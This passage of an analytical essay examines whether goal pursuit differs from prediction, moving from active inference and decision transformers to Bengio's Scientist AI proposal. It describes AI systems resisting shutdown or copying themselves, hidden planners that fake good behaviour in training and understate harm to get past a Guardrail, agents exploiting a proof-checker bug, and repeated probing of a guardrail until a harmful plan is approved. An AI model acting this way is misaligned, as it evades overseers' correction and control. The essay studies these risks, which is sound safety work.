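The first term measures how surprising the policy's likely observations $x$ would be under the goal distribution. The second measures how much the policy is expected to reveal about the hidden state $z$.

If we leave out the second term for now, and the walker's goal distribution puts 0.73 on being over the river and 0.27 on being in the village, the surprise is 0.31 over the river and 1.31 in the village. The difference is 1. The original rewards, 0 and 1, differ by the same amount, so the goal distribution encodes them in its logarithms. Lionel Levine notes that any bounded utility function over observations can be rewritten this way without losing anything.

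### Has the utility function gone?

The obvious objection is that active inference has only renamed the utility function. Some of the active inference literature gives reason to suspect this. *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) claims that the approach needs no explicit reward function, just after giving its model "prior preferences" for future observations and describing these as goals. *Active Inference or Control as Inference?* (2020) starts from inference-based optimal control and derives an equivalent of active inference. A system that stores a goal distribution and uses it to make every choice has an explicit utility function, even if its makers call it something else.

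Defenders can reply that they removed value functions instead, and *Embodied skillful performance* states that active inference doesn't use them. A value function gives each state the total reward that a system can expect from there onward. Calculating it often takes most of the computation in planning, so doing without it would be a real change in how a brain or a robot computes. But the same paper gives active inference a prior preference over sensory outcomes, which serves as a utility function.

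Friston and colleagues show that expected utility, bonuses for exploring and a bias toward optimism all follow from their formulation, which suggests that utility is a special case of inference. That could be right about the mathematics, but it wouldn't follow that creatures have no preferences, just as deriving temperature from the motion of molecules doesn't show that nothing is hot.

The second term in the score gives defenders a better reply, because a utility maximiser has no equivalent. A maximiser values information only when it might improve a later decision, whereas the active predictor values it directly, which Lionel Levine describes as a less demanding substitute for planning. This affects behaviour. Learning whether the number of blades of grass on the village green is even adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the score. If the walker is indifferent to the count itself and her goal distribution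 favours being over the river by only 0.5, she will go to the village and count grass, but if it favours the river by 1, she will cross. So the theory is more than a translation of utility theory, but it adds a second thing to value, which is little help to someone hoping to explain action without values.

Critics have also asked why a creature that avoids surprise doesn't find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Levine gives the standard answer that a dark room is surprising under the goal distribution and scores low on the information term because there is little to learn there. A creature that compared its observations only with its own forecasts would go to the room. So for a predictor to act sensibly on its surprise, it needs a goal distribution that differs from its forecast.

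*On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) puts both methods into the same notation and reaches a similar conclusion. Both methods start with a model of how states, actions and observations depend on each other. Millidge and colleagues call inference in that model "value-free" and say it won't produce adaptive behaviour by itself. Control as inference adds value through the separate variable for success, so its model of the world can stay accurate. Active inference puts value into the model, which biases its predictions toward outcomes the creature prefers. Millidge's *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) describes the difference as encoding goals through priors or through conditioning. This difference also affects exploration, since active inference favours actions that yield informative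 observations, while control as inference explores only at random.

This seems to me the most important result for the dispute, because if inference and goal pursuit were the same process, neither method would need to add anything. Inference and goal pursuit share a way of calculating, but pursuing a goal requires something more.

That ingredient also responds differently to evidence. Suppose both walkers learn that floods have closed every crossing for a month. An accurate expectation of being over the river should fall almost to zero. A goal should not change, so a walker who wants to cross will look for a boat. A system that used a single distribution as both expectation and goal would have to ignore the news or give up its goal. The active predictor in Lionel Levine's survey avoids this problem because it keeps its world-model and its goal distribution separate.

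### Doing what winners did

In 2021 Lili Chen, Kevin Lu and colleagues built a system that acts by prediction more literally. Their *decision transformer* uses the same kind of network as language models. They trained it to predict a player's next action, using records of play that listed each action with the situation and the score the player went on to earn. To make it play well, they set the future score to a high value and had it predict the action of a player who would go on to earn that score.

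A reader's comment on *On Goal-Models*, a 2026 essay by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, uses these systems as a model of acting without a utility function. The network doesn't rank outcomes or learn while it plays, but according to the commenter it does a decent job with little computation. But the scores in its training data came from a reward function that someone chose, and someone also chose to ask the network for a high score.

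The commenter also lists several faults, and they are instructive because they show what a predictor misses when it stands in for a planner. One is that the network doesn't reliably pick the action most likely to bring about the result. Suppose that 90 percent of walkers in the records took the near bridge and half of them got across, while 10 percent went upstream and all got across. Among those who crossed, the share who took the near bridge is

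$$\frac{0.9\times0.5}{0.9\times0.5+0.1\times1}\approx0.82$$

A network that predicts what a successful walker did will therefore choose the near bridge 82 percent of the time, although going upstream never fails.

Another fault is that the network doesn't represent cause. Suppose the records come from local people who can smell a frost and use the near bridge only when it's safe. Everyone in the records who took the near bridge crossed quickly. If the network can't detect frost and is asked for a quick crossing, it will choose the near bridge every day, including the days when it's shut. The network's choice isn't evidence that the bridge is open, as the locals' choice was, because it doesn't depend on what they knew.

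The third fault is that the network predicts it will choose as badly later on as the average person in the records. Suppose a path across the fields reaches the river only if you turn left at an unmarked fork, which one walker in five does. The road gets people there half the time, and equal numbers take each route. About 71 percent of those who arrive came by road (0.5/0.7), so the network usually takes the road. Yet the fields are the better route for the network, because its assumption of success would lead it to turn left at the fork. The commenter says that fixing this fully amounts to searching through the possible sequences of actions, which is ordinary planning and can take a lot of computation.

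### Whether you will and whether to

People also predict their own future choices, and philosophers have long argued about how these predictions relate to decisions. You can predict that you will lose a match, or you can decide to throw it. Hieronymi (2026) points out in *Prediction and Decision* that you end up with the same view of the future either way. She distinguishes the two by the questions they answer. A prediction answers *whether you will lose*, which anyone could ask about anyone, and you answer it with evidence, such as how well your opponent plays. A decision answers *whether to lose*, which is a question about what to do, and you answer it with whatever you think counts in favour of losing, such as saving your strength.

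In one of her examples, neuroscientists put a chip in your brain and tell you that they will make you go for a walk at lunchtime. You believe them, so you predict that you will walk, but the prediction doesn't make you do it. For the walk to be intentional, the scientists must also make you decide to go, and you will then go for some reason that favours walking, not because of the evidence that you will.

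By this standard, the assumption of success in planning as inference is a strange premise. The walker has no evidence that her day will go well. She assumes it will because success is better, which is the kind of reason that bears on what to do. If she assumed failure instead, with the sign of each reward reversed, the inference would be just as valid, and she would go to the village 73 percent of the time. She therefore can't use inference to choose which assumption to make.

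Hieronymi rejects the idea, descended from Kant, that prediction and decision belong to separate points of view and that you can't decide to do something while you are certain that you will do it. Suppose your best friend is sure that you will adopt a child, and you trust her judgment. You can be confident that you will adopt before you have made up your mind, and as the reasons become clear to you, you trust her judgment more. Confidence that your resolve will hold can even be one of your reasons for starting something difficult.

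Predicting a choice causes problems when you think the choice is a mistake. Philosophers use the example of Professor Procrastinate, who ought to write a book review but knows he will put it off. Hieronymi thinks he should decline the invitation if he can't find a way to make himself write it. This sensible planning resembles what the decision transformer does when it avoids the fields, except that Procrastinate correctly predicts his own behavior, while the network predicts other people's.

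A defender of the one-process view could answer that a decision is also a computation in the brain, perhaps one over probabilities. Hieronymi's distinction doesn't rule that out, but it gives a reason to keep two words. You can have evidence that you will do something without having reasons to do it, or the reverse, and people plan differently in those cases.

### Cathedrals and rockets

Even if goals differ from predictions, they may not be utility functions. In *On Goal-Models*, Ngo proposes thinking of an intelligent agent's goals as *goal-models*, which are the same kind of thing as world-models except that they represent how the agent wants the world to be. He takes the idea from theories like active inference, which treat beliefs and goals as similar structures. One attraction is that we can meaningfully ask how far the world is from the goal.

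Ngo calls utility functions "global but shallow" and goal-models "local but deep". A utility function has to score every possible world, so the usual examples depend on simple features, such as how much bread someone eats. An architect who wants to build a great cathedral has a rich idea of how its parts should fit together, but she may not know how to score the cathedrals that fall short of it, or which gambles between them she would accept.

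She can still make progress by making whatever changes bring the building closer to her ideal. Similarly, a guided rocket keeps checking whether it is on course, without calculating how bad it would be to miss by a mile to the north. Ngo grants that this works best near the goal. A student who hopes to run a large company can't get there by small corrections, so she has to choose between plans by how likely each is to succeed. He suggests that her standard for choosing comes from another steering process, in which people adjust their lives to fit an idea of who they are.

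Whether this replaces utility functions depends on how complete a goal-model is. If it gives a probability to every observation, the logarithm of that probability is a utility function, so nothing has been replaced. If it describes an ideal and leaves everything far from that ideal unranked, it differs from a utility function and resembles the incomplete preferences that Thornley defends. The architect is a good example of the second kind. Ngo calls the idea inchoate and says he doesn't know what a world-model is, so he hasn't yet defined the idea precisely enough to test.

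### When is a goal the shorter description?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished between predicting a system from its mechanism, as we do with planets, and taking the *intentional stance*, which means predicting it by attributing beliefs and wants to it, as we do with animals. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) interprets him as holding, roughly, that no fact independent of observers settles whether a system pursues goals, and that we can only say how well such a description works.

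In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned this into a calculation. They describe a *device* by a rule from inputs to outputs and an *agent* by a function that it optimises, then use Bayes' rule to work out how probable each description is, given the behaviour. As a simplified example, suppose a cleaning robot crosses 20 squares due east to its charger, on an open floor of 1,024 squares, with four possible moves at each step. Listing the moves one by one takes 40 bits. Naming the charger's square as the goal takes 10 bits, and the moves follow from it. The rule "always go east" is the shortest description, at 2 bits, so on this evidence the robot is probably a device.

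If the robot also starts from other sides of the charger and goes straight there each time, a rule that lists one direction per run takes 12 bits after six runs, while the goal still takes only 10. As the situations become more varied, the goal description becomes shorter relative to the rule. *Agents and Devices* illustrates its method with movements in a toy grid, and later researchers have tried similar tests in more complex settings.

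*Discovering Agents* (2022) objects that such a test considers only what a system actually does, and works poorly in simple settings where few behaviours are possible. It proposes defining agents instead as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. This definition excludes the thermostat, which failed the air-conditioner test.

Even tests of that kind leave the walkers' problem unsolved. Lionel Levine describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt about agents that do well under many changes to their environment. If we know what such an agent values, we can work out its model of what causes what from its choices. Suppose a medical program must choose between two treatments. A always cures people who have a hidden condition, B works only on people who don't, and experimenters vary how common the condition is. If the program switches from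 B to A when 30 percent of patients have the condition, and values all cures equally, it must estimate that B cures about 43 percent of those without it, since 0.3 × 1 ≈ 0.7 × 0.43. But a program that estimated that B always worked on those patients, and valued each of B's cures about 43 percent as much as one of A's because of side effects, would switch at the same point. As with Ramsey's walker at the crossroads, we can work out what the program expects only if we already know what it prefers, or the reverse.

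*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) goes further and doubts that we can, even in principle, sort systems into agents and non-agents by their behaviour, because an observer can usually interpret one system as an agent in many ways. This is a good reason not to expect a yes-or-no answer to whether a system is an agent. Some interpretations can still be more useful than others, and measuring how much a goal simplifies the description of a system's behaviour can still be informative.

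The essay *Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* proposes such a measure, which compares the lengths of two descriptions of a system's behaviour. The first is the shortest program that produces the behaviour. The second is the shortest utility function that the behaviour maximises, plus the bits needed to pick out this behaviour from all the others that maximise the same function. The *telos margin* is roughly how much shorter the second description is. Shah's construction, which rewards a system for doing whatever it does, saves nothing because it has to contain the whole behaviour. A function that scores everything 0 is very short, but every behaviour maximises it, so almost all the bits go into specifying the actual behaviour.

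According to the essay, a pocket calculator has almost no margin, since the only goal we could give it is to do the sums it does. A machine that turns everything into paperclips has an enormous margin, and human beings come somewhere in between. But if the paperclip machine consists of a general planning program and a short description of paperclips, the two together are also a short program for its behaviour. The margin then can't be much larger than the length of the planning program, however cleverly the machine responds to obstacles. So a fair comparison needs some agreement about how much planning machinery to assume without counting it as part of the goal description.

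Whether a system seems to have a goal depends as much on the situations considered as on the measure used. *Chess bots do not have goals*, an essay on an online forum, argues that a chess program has no goal of winning in the real world, even though "trying to win" explains its moves very well. The program doesn't look for extra games to win, set traps for weaker players or protest when its opponent makes an illegal move. The essay defines a goal as a utility function with a simple description, and argues that "trying to win" fails to predict what the program does in the real world.

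An employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns about the dangers of advanced AI, replied that chess programs are safe because they are narrow, not because they lack goals. They can only output moves, which are harmless. The two writers largely agree about what the programs do. The explicit utility function of a traditional chess program ranks only board positions, so the program would sacrifice its queen to win but would never try to bribe its opponent.

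## Can a capable reasoner be built with no goals of its own?

Many researchers worry that a system more general than a chess program will copy itself to another computer so that its owner can't switch it off. Their worry rests on an argument about goals. Suppose a system's goal is to keep a bridge open. It has a 90 percent chance of succeeding if it keeps running and a 20 percent chance if someone shuts it down. If it assigns a utility of 1 to an open bridge and 0 to a closed one, its expected utility is 0.9 if it keeps running and 0.2 if it is shut down. So it has a reason to prevent the shutdown, although nobody gave it survival as a goal. It also has a reason to acquire money, computers and influence, because they help with almost any goal.

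The argument assumes a goal about the world. A system that only estimates probabilities can calculate and report the same two numbers, but nothing in it makes it prefer 0.9 to 0.2. If someone could build a capable reasoner like this, the usual arguments that advanced AI will seek power or resist shutdown wouldn't apply to it unless it acquired goals in the process.

### Oracles, tools and services

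In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined the idea of an *oracle*, an AI system that only answers questions. Restricting a system to answering questions doesn't remove its goals, though. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that an oracle with goals of its own could use its answers to influence the world. Armstrong and a colleague later suggested a way to remove the incentive to do this. A random device occasionally erases the answer before anyone reads it, and the oracle receives a reward only when this happens, so it gains no reward by manipulating a reader.

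Also in 2012, Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed building *tools* instead of agents. His example was Google Maps, which works out the best route and displays it but doesn't drive the car. Such a program may well contain an explicit utility function, since it has to score routes, but it doesn't carry out the option that scores highest.

In 2019, Eric Drexler proposed a large collection of *services*, each of which does one bounded job, such as designing a bridge or checking the design, and then stops. Some would develop new services. According to the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), Drexler already thought that AI research, increasingly done by tools, could become superhumanly intelligent without containing any agent. The review adds that a system of specialised tools might still behave like an agent as a whole.

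### Who said the bridge was open?

The most developed proposal is Scientist AI, from the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and LawZero, the research organisation he founded. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) make the mathematical case for it in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They think current models pick up unintended goals because they learn to imitate people, who have drives such as self-preservation, and because developers then reward outputs for their effect on whoever rates them.

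To deal with imitation, Scientist AI would label its training data. Direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements count as facts. Nearly everything else is recorded as something someone said, with the source and date. A greeting such as "Hello!" becomes "Yoshua said 'Hello!'", and a web page on which the Flat Earth Society claims that the Earth constantly accelerates upward becomes the true statement that the society claimed this in 2025.

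A neural network, the Predictor, then learns to estimate the probability that a statement is true in a given context. Training can only approximate its target, the *Bayesian posterior*, which is the probability that results from updating on all the records, much as Solomonoff's predictor updates on a string of 0s and 1s.

Here is how the labels could help. Suppose a bridge is equally likely to be open or closed. A hotel owner writes that it's open. She would write this 95 percent of the time if it were open and 80 percent of the time if it were closed, because she wants guests. A police officer writes that it's closed, which he would do 90 percent of the time if it were closed and 5 percent if it were open. The probability that it's closed is

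$$\frac{0.5\times0.8\times0.9}{0.5\times0.8\times0.9+0.5\times0.95\times0.05}\approx0.94$$

So the probability that the bridge is open is about 6 percent, but the probability that another hotel owner with the same habits will write that it's open is 81 percent. A model that imitates hotel websites learns to estimate the second kind of probability, and its readers may mistake it for the first. The Predictor should be able to estimate both. It has to represent the owner's wish for guests in order to discount what she wrote, but it uses that wish only to explain her words.

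The training data may never state as a fact that the bridge is closed. So whenever someone makes a claim, a second component called the Explainer must propose, as one possible explanation, that the claim is true. It also proposes other statements that may be relevant, such as "there was a frost last night". The Predictor gives each of these a probability and averages its answer over several sets of them, much as a language model can average over different pieces of written reasoning. Training also penalises inconsistent probabilities, such as near certainty that there was a frost and that frost closes the bridge, but a probability above 50% that the bridge is open.

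This works only if the truth is usually the best explanation of what people say. Bengio and colleagues argue that it is, because a single fact can account for statements by many people in many languages. They present this as an assumption for engineers to test. It seems safest for claims about bridges and much less safe where most writers have copied the same mistake, because the copying is then enough to explain the text.

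### Forecasts that come true because someone made them

The other way a system can acquire goals is through training that rewards its answers for their effects. In 2019 the researcher Abram Demski wrote a story about a prediction machine whose makers begin to suspect that it might learn to make self-fulfilling prophecies.

Suppose a trusted system publishes the probability that a bank will fail. If it publishes 5 percent, customers stay calm and the bank has a 5 percent chance of failing. If it publishes 99 percent, they all rush to withdraw their money and the bank has a 99 percent chance of failing. Both forecasts are accurate once they are public. But the expected logarithmic penalty is about 0.20 for the 5 percent forecast and 0.06 for the 99 percent forecast, because a near-certain failure is easier to predict. Developers who trained the system on the results of its published forecasts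 would unintentionally push it to cause bank failures.

Scientist AI's training would use only a fixed set of past records. Engineers couldn't even choose between two versions of the Predictor by checking which had done better in use. If the bank fails, that fact can go into the data for a later training run as an ordinary record. The Predictor may still answer questions about what its own forecasts would cause, since predicting an effect is different from earning a reward for it.

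This removes the pressure towards panic, but something still has to choose which forecast to publish. The *scaffold*, ordinary code outside the network that people can read, does this. It gets a prediction of what would happen after each possible announcement, finds the announcements that would stay accurate once public, and chooses between them by a written rule, such as picking the one with the least predicted harm. If none would stay accurate, it picks one that comes close. The system as a whole now prefers that banks survive, but that preference is in a rule that a person wrote and others can inspect.

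Bengio and colleagues also try to define mathematically what it means for a predictor not to favour any future. Roughly, if the evidence is symmetric between two futures, the predictor should treat them alike. In one of their examples, a number moves one step left or right at a time. If the predictor announces a probability between 1/4 and 3/4 that the number will move right, that becomes the actual probability, so every forecast in that range is accurate. A predictor could therefore steer the number to 10 using only accurate forecasts, by announcing 3/4 whenever the number is below 10 and 1/4 whenever it's above.

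The symmetry condition rules out this predictor, which announces 3/4 at both 5 and −5. The condition requires a predictor that announces 3/4 at 5 to announce 1/4 at −5. But a predictor that steers the number to 0 satisfies the condition, because 0 is its own mirror image. The condition therefore rules out only preferences that break a symmetry, and few of the outcomes people care about have an exact mirror image. An open bridge and a closed one aren't mirror images, for example, because they have different causes and effects. The proposal also requires only the training process to be symmetric, because a half-trained predictor will break the symmetry through ordinary mistakes.

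### A planner hidden in the Predictor

Training might produce goals even if it never rewards a system for affecting the world. Hubinger and colleagues, who described the maze program with the red doors, also described a worse case, in which a network might come to contain a planner with a goal of its own. The planner performs well during training so that the developers will deploy the network, then pursues its own goal afterwards. A predictor like this would answer honestly almost everywhere and give false reassurance in the few cases that mattered.

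Scientist AI has a check, called the Guardrail, that such a planner would have to defeat. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold queries the Predictor for the probability of a specified harm if it releases the answer and if it doesn't. It compares the two probabilities in log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. If releasing the answer would raise the probability of harm from 0.1 to 0.3 percent, the log-odds would rise by about 1.1, and a scaffold with a limit of 1 would withhold the answer. Because the Guardrail relies on the Predictor's own estimates, a hidden planner could get past it by understating the probability of harm.

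The paper's main theorem limits how likely training is to produce a predictor that does this. Imagine sorting all possible predictors into bands by the size of their training penalty. In each band, some fraction of the randomly initialised networks, before any training, would be dangerous. Call the largest of these fractions $R$, and let $C$ be the most that training can multiply the fraction within any band. Then at every stage of training

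$$P(\text{dangerous predictor})\le C\times R$$

If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. The proof is short because it assumes the limit $C$ exists. The usefulness of the bound depends almost entirely on whether $R$ and $C$ are in fact small.

Bengio and colleagues argue that $R$ is small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. They imagine the Guardrail supervising a mental-health chatbot. To do severe harm to 100 healthy users, the chatbot might need the Guardrail to wrongly approve 100 bad replies for each user, or 10,000 in total. If each wrong approval had an independent 1 percent chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$. They offer this only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent.

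That caveat matters because a neural network's errors often have a common cause. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the Predictor has misunderstood how vulnerable people respond to flattery, and that this one misunderstanding would lead to all 10,000 approvals. Then the chance of disaster is 1 percent. The paper's reply is that a misunderstanding on that scale would clash with other evidence and so raise the training penalty. This is plausible for subjects that are common in the data, but less so for rare ones.

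As for $C$, the claim is that training contains no signal pointing towards harm, so it could favour dangerous predictors only by accident. Someone who shares Hubinger and colleagues' worry would answer that such an accident may not be so unlikely. Predicting people means predicting their plans, and a network might get good at this by developing a general ability to plan. If that ability tends to come with a goal, training would favour networks with goals because they predict well. A network that can plan needn't have a goal of its own, as the system that predicted Anna's walk shows, but nobody knows how often trained networks that can plan also have one.

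The Explainer gives some protection, since a hidden scheme would have to appear in the written explanations or else make the Predictor's answers inconsistent. Bengio and colleagues concede that this is only a partial solution, because a network might encode beliefs that never appear in its statements. They also say that neither $R$ nor $C$ can be calculated directly in practice. Testers could train many networks and look for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that $R$ is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

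A simpler fallback result is that, with enough computation, the Predictor would match the Bayesian posterior, which has no hidden planner trying to deceive anyone. But even this result relies on the paper's unproven assumption that the Guardrail would be good enough if it used the posterior itself. Many individually acceptable answers could still add up to a harmful result.

### What the proposal leaves open

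Under the theorem's definition, a predictor is dangerous if deploying it would raise the risk of harm too much according to the *posterior*. If the data contain no sign of some hazard, even a perfect Predictor will miss it, and the theorem will still hold. The designers also have to define harm. The paper does not cover mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power, deliberate misuse, or interactions between several such predictors.

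The most practical gap is that Bengio and colleagues list requirements for the program that separates facts from claims but don't provide the program. In a textbook, for instance, it would have to separate the measurements from the author's opinions. When in doubt it is supposed to record a claim, which is sensible because treating a fact as a claim only loses some information, while treating a claim as a fact makes the Predictor certain of something that may be false. If a present-day language model did the labelling, it would mislabel some claims as facts.

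Developers would also have to train the Predictor as a large network from scratch on the relabelled data, rather than start from an existing language model. The paper argues that the Predictor could in principle predict text as well as current models trained with the same data and computing power, but reports no experiments. In late July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components of Scientist AI at scale, but the announcement gives no results.

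### Would agents win anyway?

In 2016 the writer gwern argued that agents will beat tools, even if tools are possible. An agent can act without waiting for a person to read its advice. It can also become more intelligent by choosing what to read, which experiments to run and how long to think about each problem. The value of computation gives this argument some support, because what is most useful to think about next depends on what is at stake.

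Bengio and colleagues reply that the scaffold can choose. It can search databases or run simulations, and if a learned component picks the searches, it should count as successful only when it improves the Predictor's estimates. The component may therefore read a thermometer on the bridge, but not send out the salting truck to make its forecast come true. They leave the design of a full system with tools for later. They also say that their safety argument would no longer apply if the Predictor itself learned by acting and seeing what happened.

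This could be a real handicap. In *From AGI to ASI*, a study of what might follow human-level AI, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) mention that watching someone else act may not teach a system enough about causes to make decisions itself. The network that copied local people's use of the near bridge, without being able to smell the frost, had this problem. They also suggest that a system may need active contact with the physical world to form truly new concepts. But they point out that chemical reactions and other physical processes take time however fast an AI thinks. If an experiment takes a month, asking a separate program or a person to set it up adds very little delay.

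The same study treats prediction and planning as two different searches, one through hypotheses about the world and the other through policies for acting in it. That supports the idea that someone could build a predictor without a planner. But the study measures intelligence by the average reward an agent earns across all computable tasks, so even an accurate predictor has no score until something turns its predictions into actions.

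So gwern's objection gives reasons to expect that people will build reasoners with goals, but it doesn't show that a capable reasoner must have them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes commercial pressure to move from requests like "send this email" to requests like "increase customer satisfaction". The *AGI Safety Literature Review* reports that Bostrom shares gwern's worry, particularly if several organisations are competing. A company that kept to a pure predictor for safety might lose customers to one that didn't.

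### Do long tasks require wanting?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made a stronger claim in 2023, that the ability to complete long tasks and the tendency to behave as if one wants things are more or less the same. Nobody can write a complete plan for building a power station, because too much will go wrong. Anyone who builds one has to keep working towards that target despite setbacks, and Soares says that a machine which does this wants the target in a behavioural sense. He makes no claim about its inner states, so this is an as-if goal in the terms used here. He also thinks the target needn't be the one the developers intended, and that a person who tried to shut the machine down would be another obstacle for it to get around.

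Critics replied that you could ask a good predictor what to do next, do it, and ask again when something goes wrong. You might well finish the power station that way. But if you asked the next day how to dismantle it, the predictor would help with that just as well, because the target is in your question, which you can change. This reply seems right, because the argument about shutdown needs a target that the user can't change, and success at long tasks doesn't by itself show that a system has one.

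To test the claim, one commenter gave a 70 percent chance that by December 2025 an AI system could write novels that readers would prefer, at least half the time, to a random novel from an American bookshop. If that happened, the commenter gave an 85 percent chance that a system as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it. Another participant pointed out that nobody had said how to measure whether a system is tool-like. Without an agreed measure, even an excellent novel would not help settle the argument.

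AI systems can now do some tasks that would once have counted as long. Genewein and colleagues cite the translation of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. They also discuss the Hugging Face break-in, which looks a lot like what Soares described. But the experimenters had given the agents in the break-in goals and an automatic scorer, so the wanting may have come from the set-up rather than from the ability to plan. A better test would be to give a pure predictor equally long tasks and see whether it kept pursuing the same target after the questions changed.

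### Anyone can add a goal

Turning a good predictor into an agent takes very little code. A program lists some possible actions, uses the predictor to estimate how likely each one is to achieve a chosen result, carries out the best one and repeats. Bengio and colleagues say that their guarantees don't prevent this.

The argument about shutdown then applies to the whole program. If its owner tells it to keep the bridge open, the predictor may estimate that disabling the program's off switch would raise the chance of success from 20 to 90 percent. The predictor has no preference for that outcome, but the program will act on the estimate. This design is still better than one with a goal hidden in a network, because the owner can read and change the goal, and can use the same predictor to estimate the harm each action would do.

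Scientist AI could also make other systems safer in this way. An ordinary agent would propose actions and the Guardrail would block those it judged too risky, so nobody would have to trust the agent. But the agent may search for actions that the Guardrail wrongly approves. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which agents at a simulated mathematics conference had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent discovered that a bug in the automatic proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others soon copied it. Some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers but had no power to stop the cheating.

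A Guardrail has the same weakness as that proof checker. Suppose it wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000. If harmful plans turn up only occasionally and by chance, it will rarely approve one. But if an agent can keep revising a harmful plan, and each version has an independent one-in-10,000 chance of approval, the agent has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through in 10,000 attempts. An agent that learned from each refusal would need fewer attempts. Bengio and colleagues leave the safety of such combined systems to future work.
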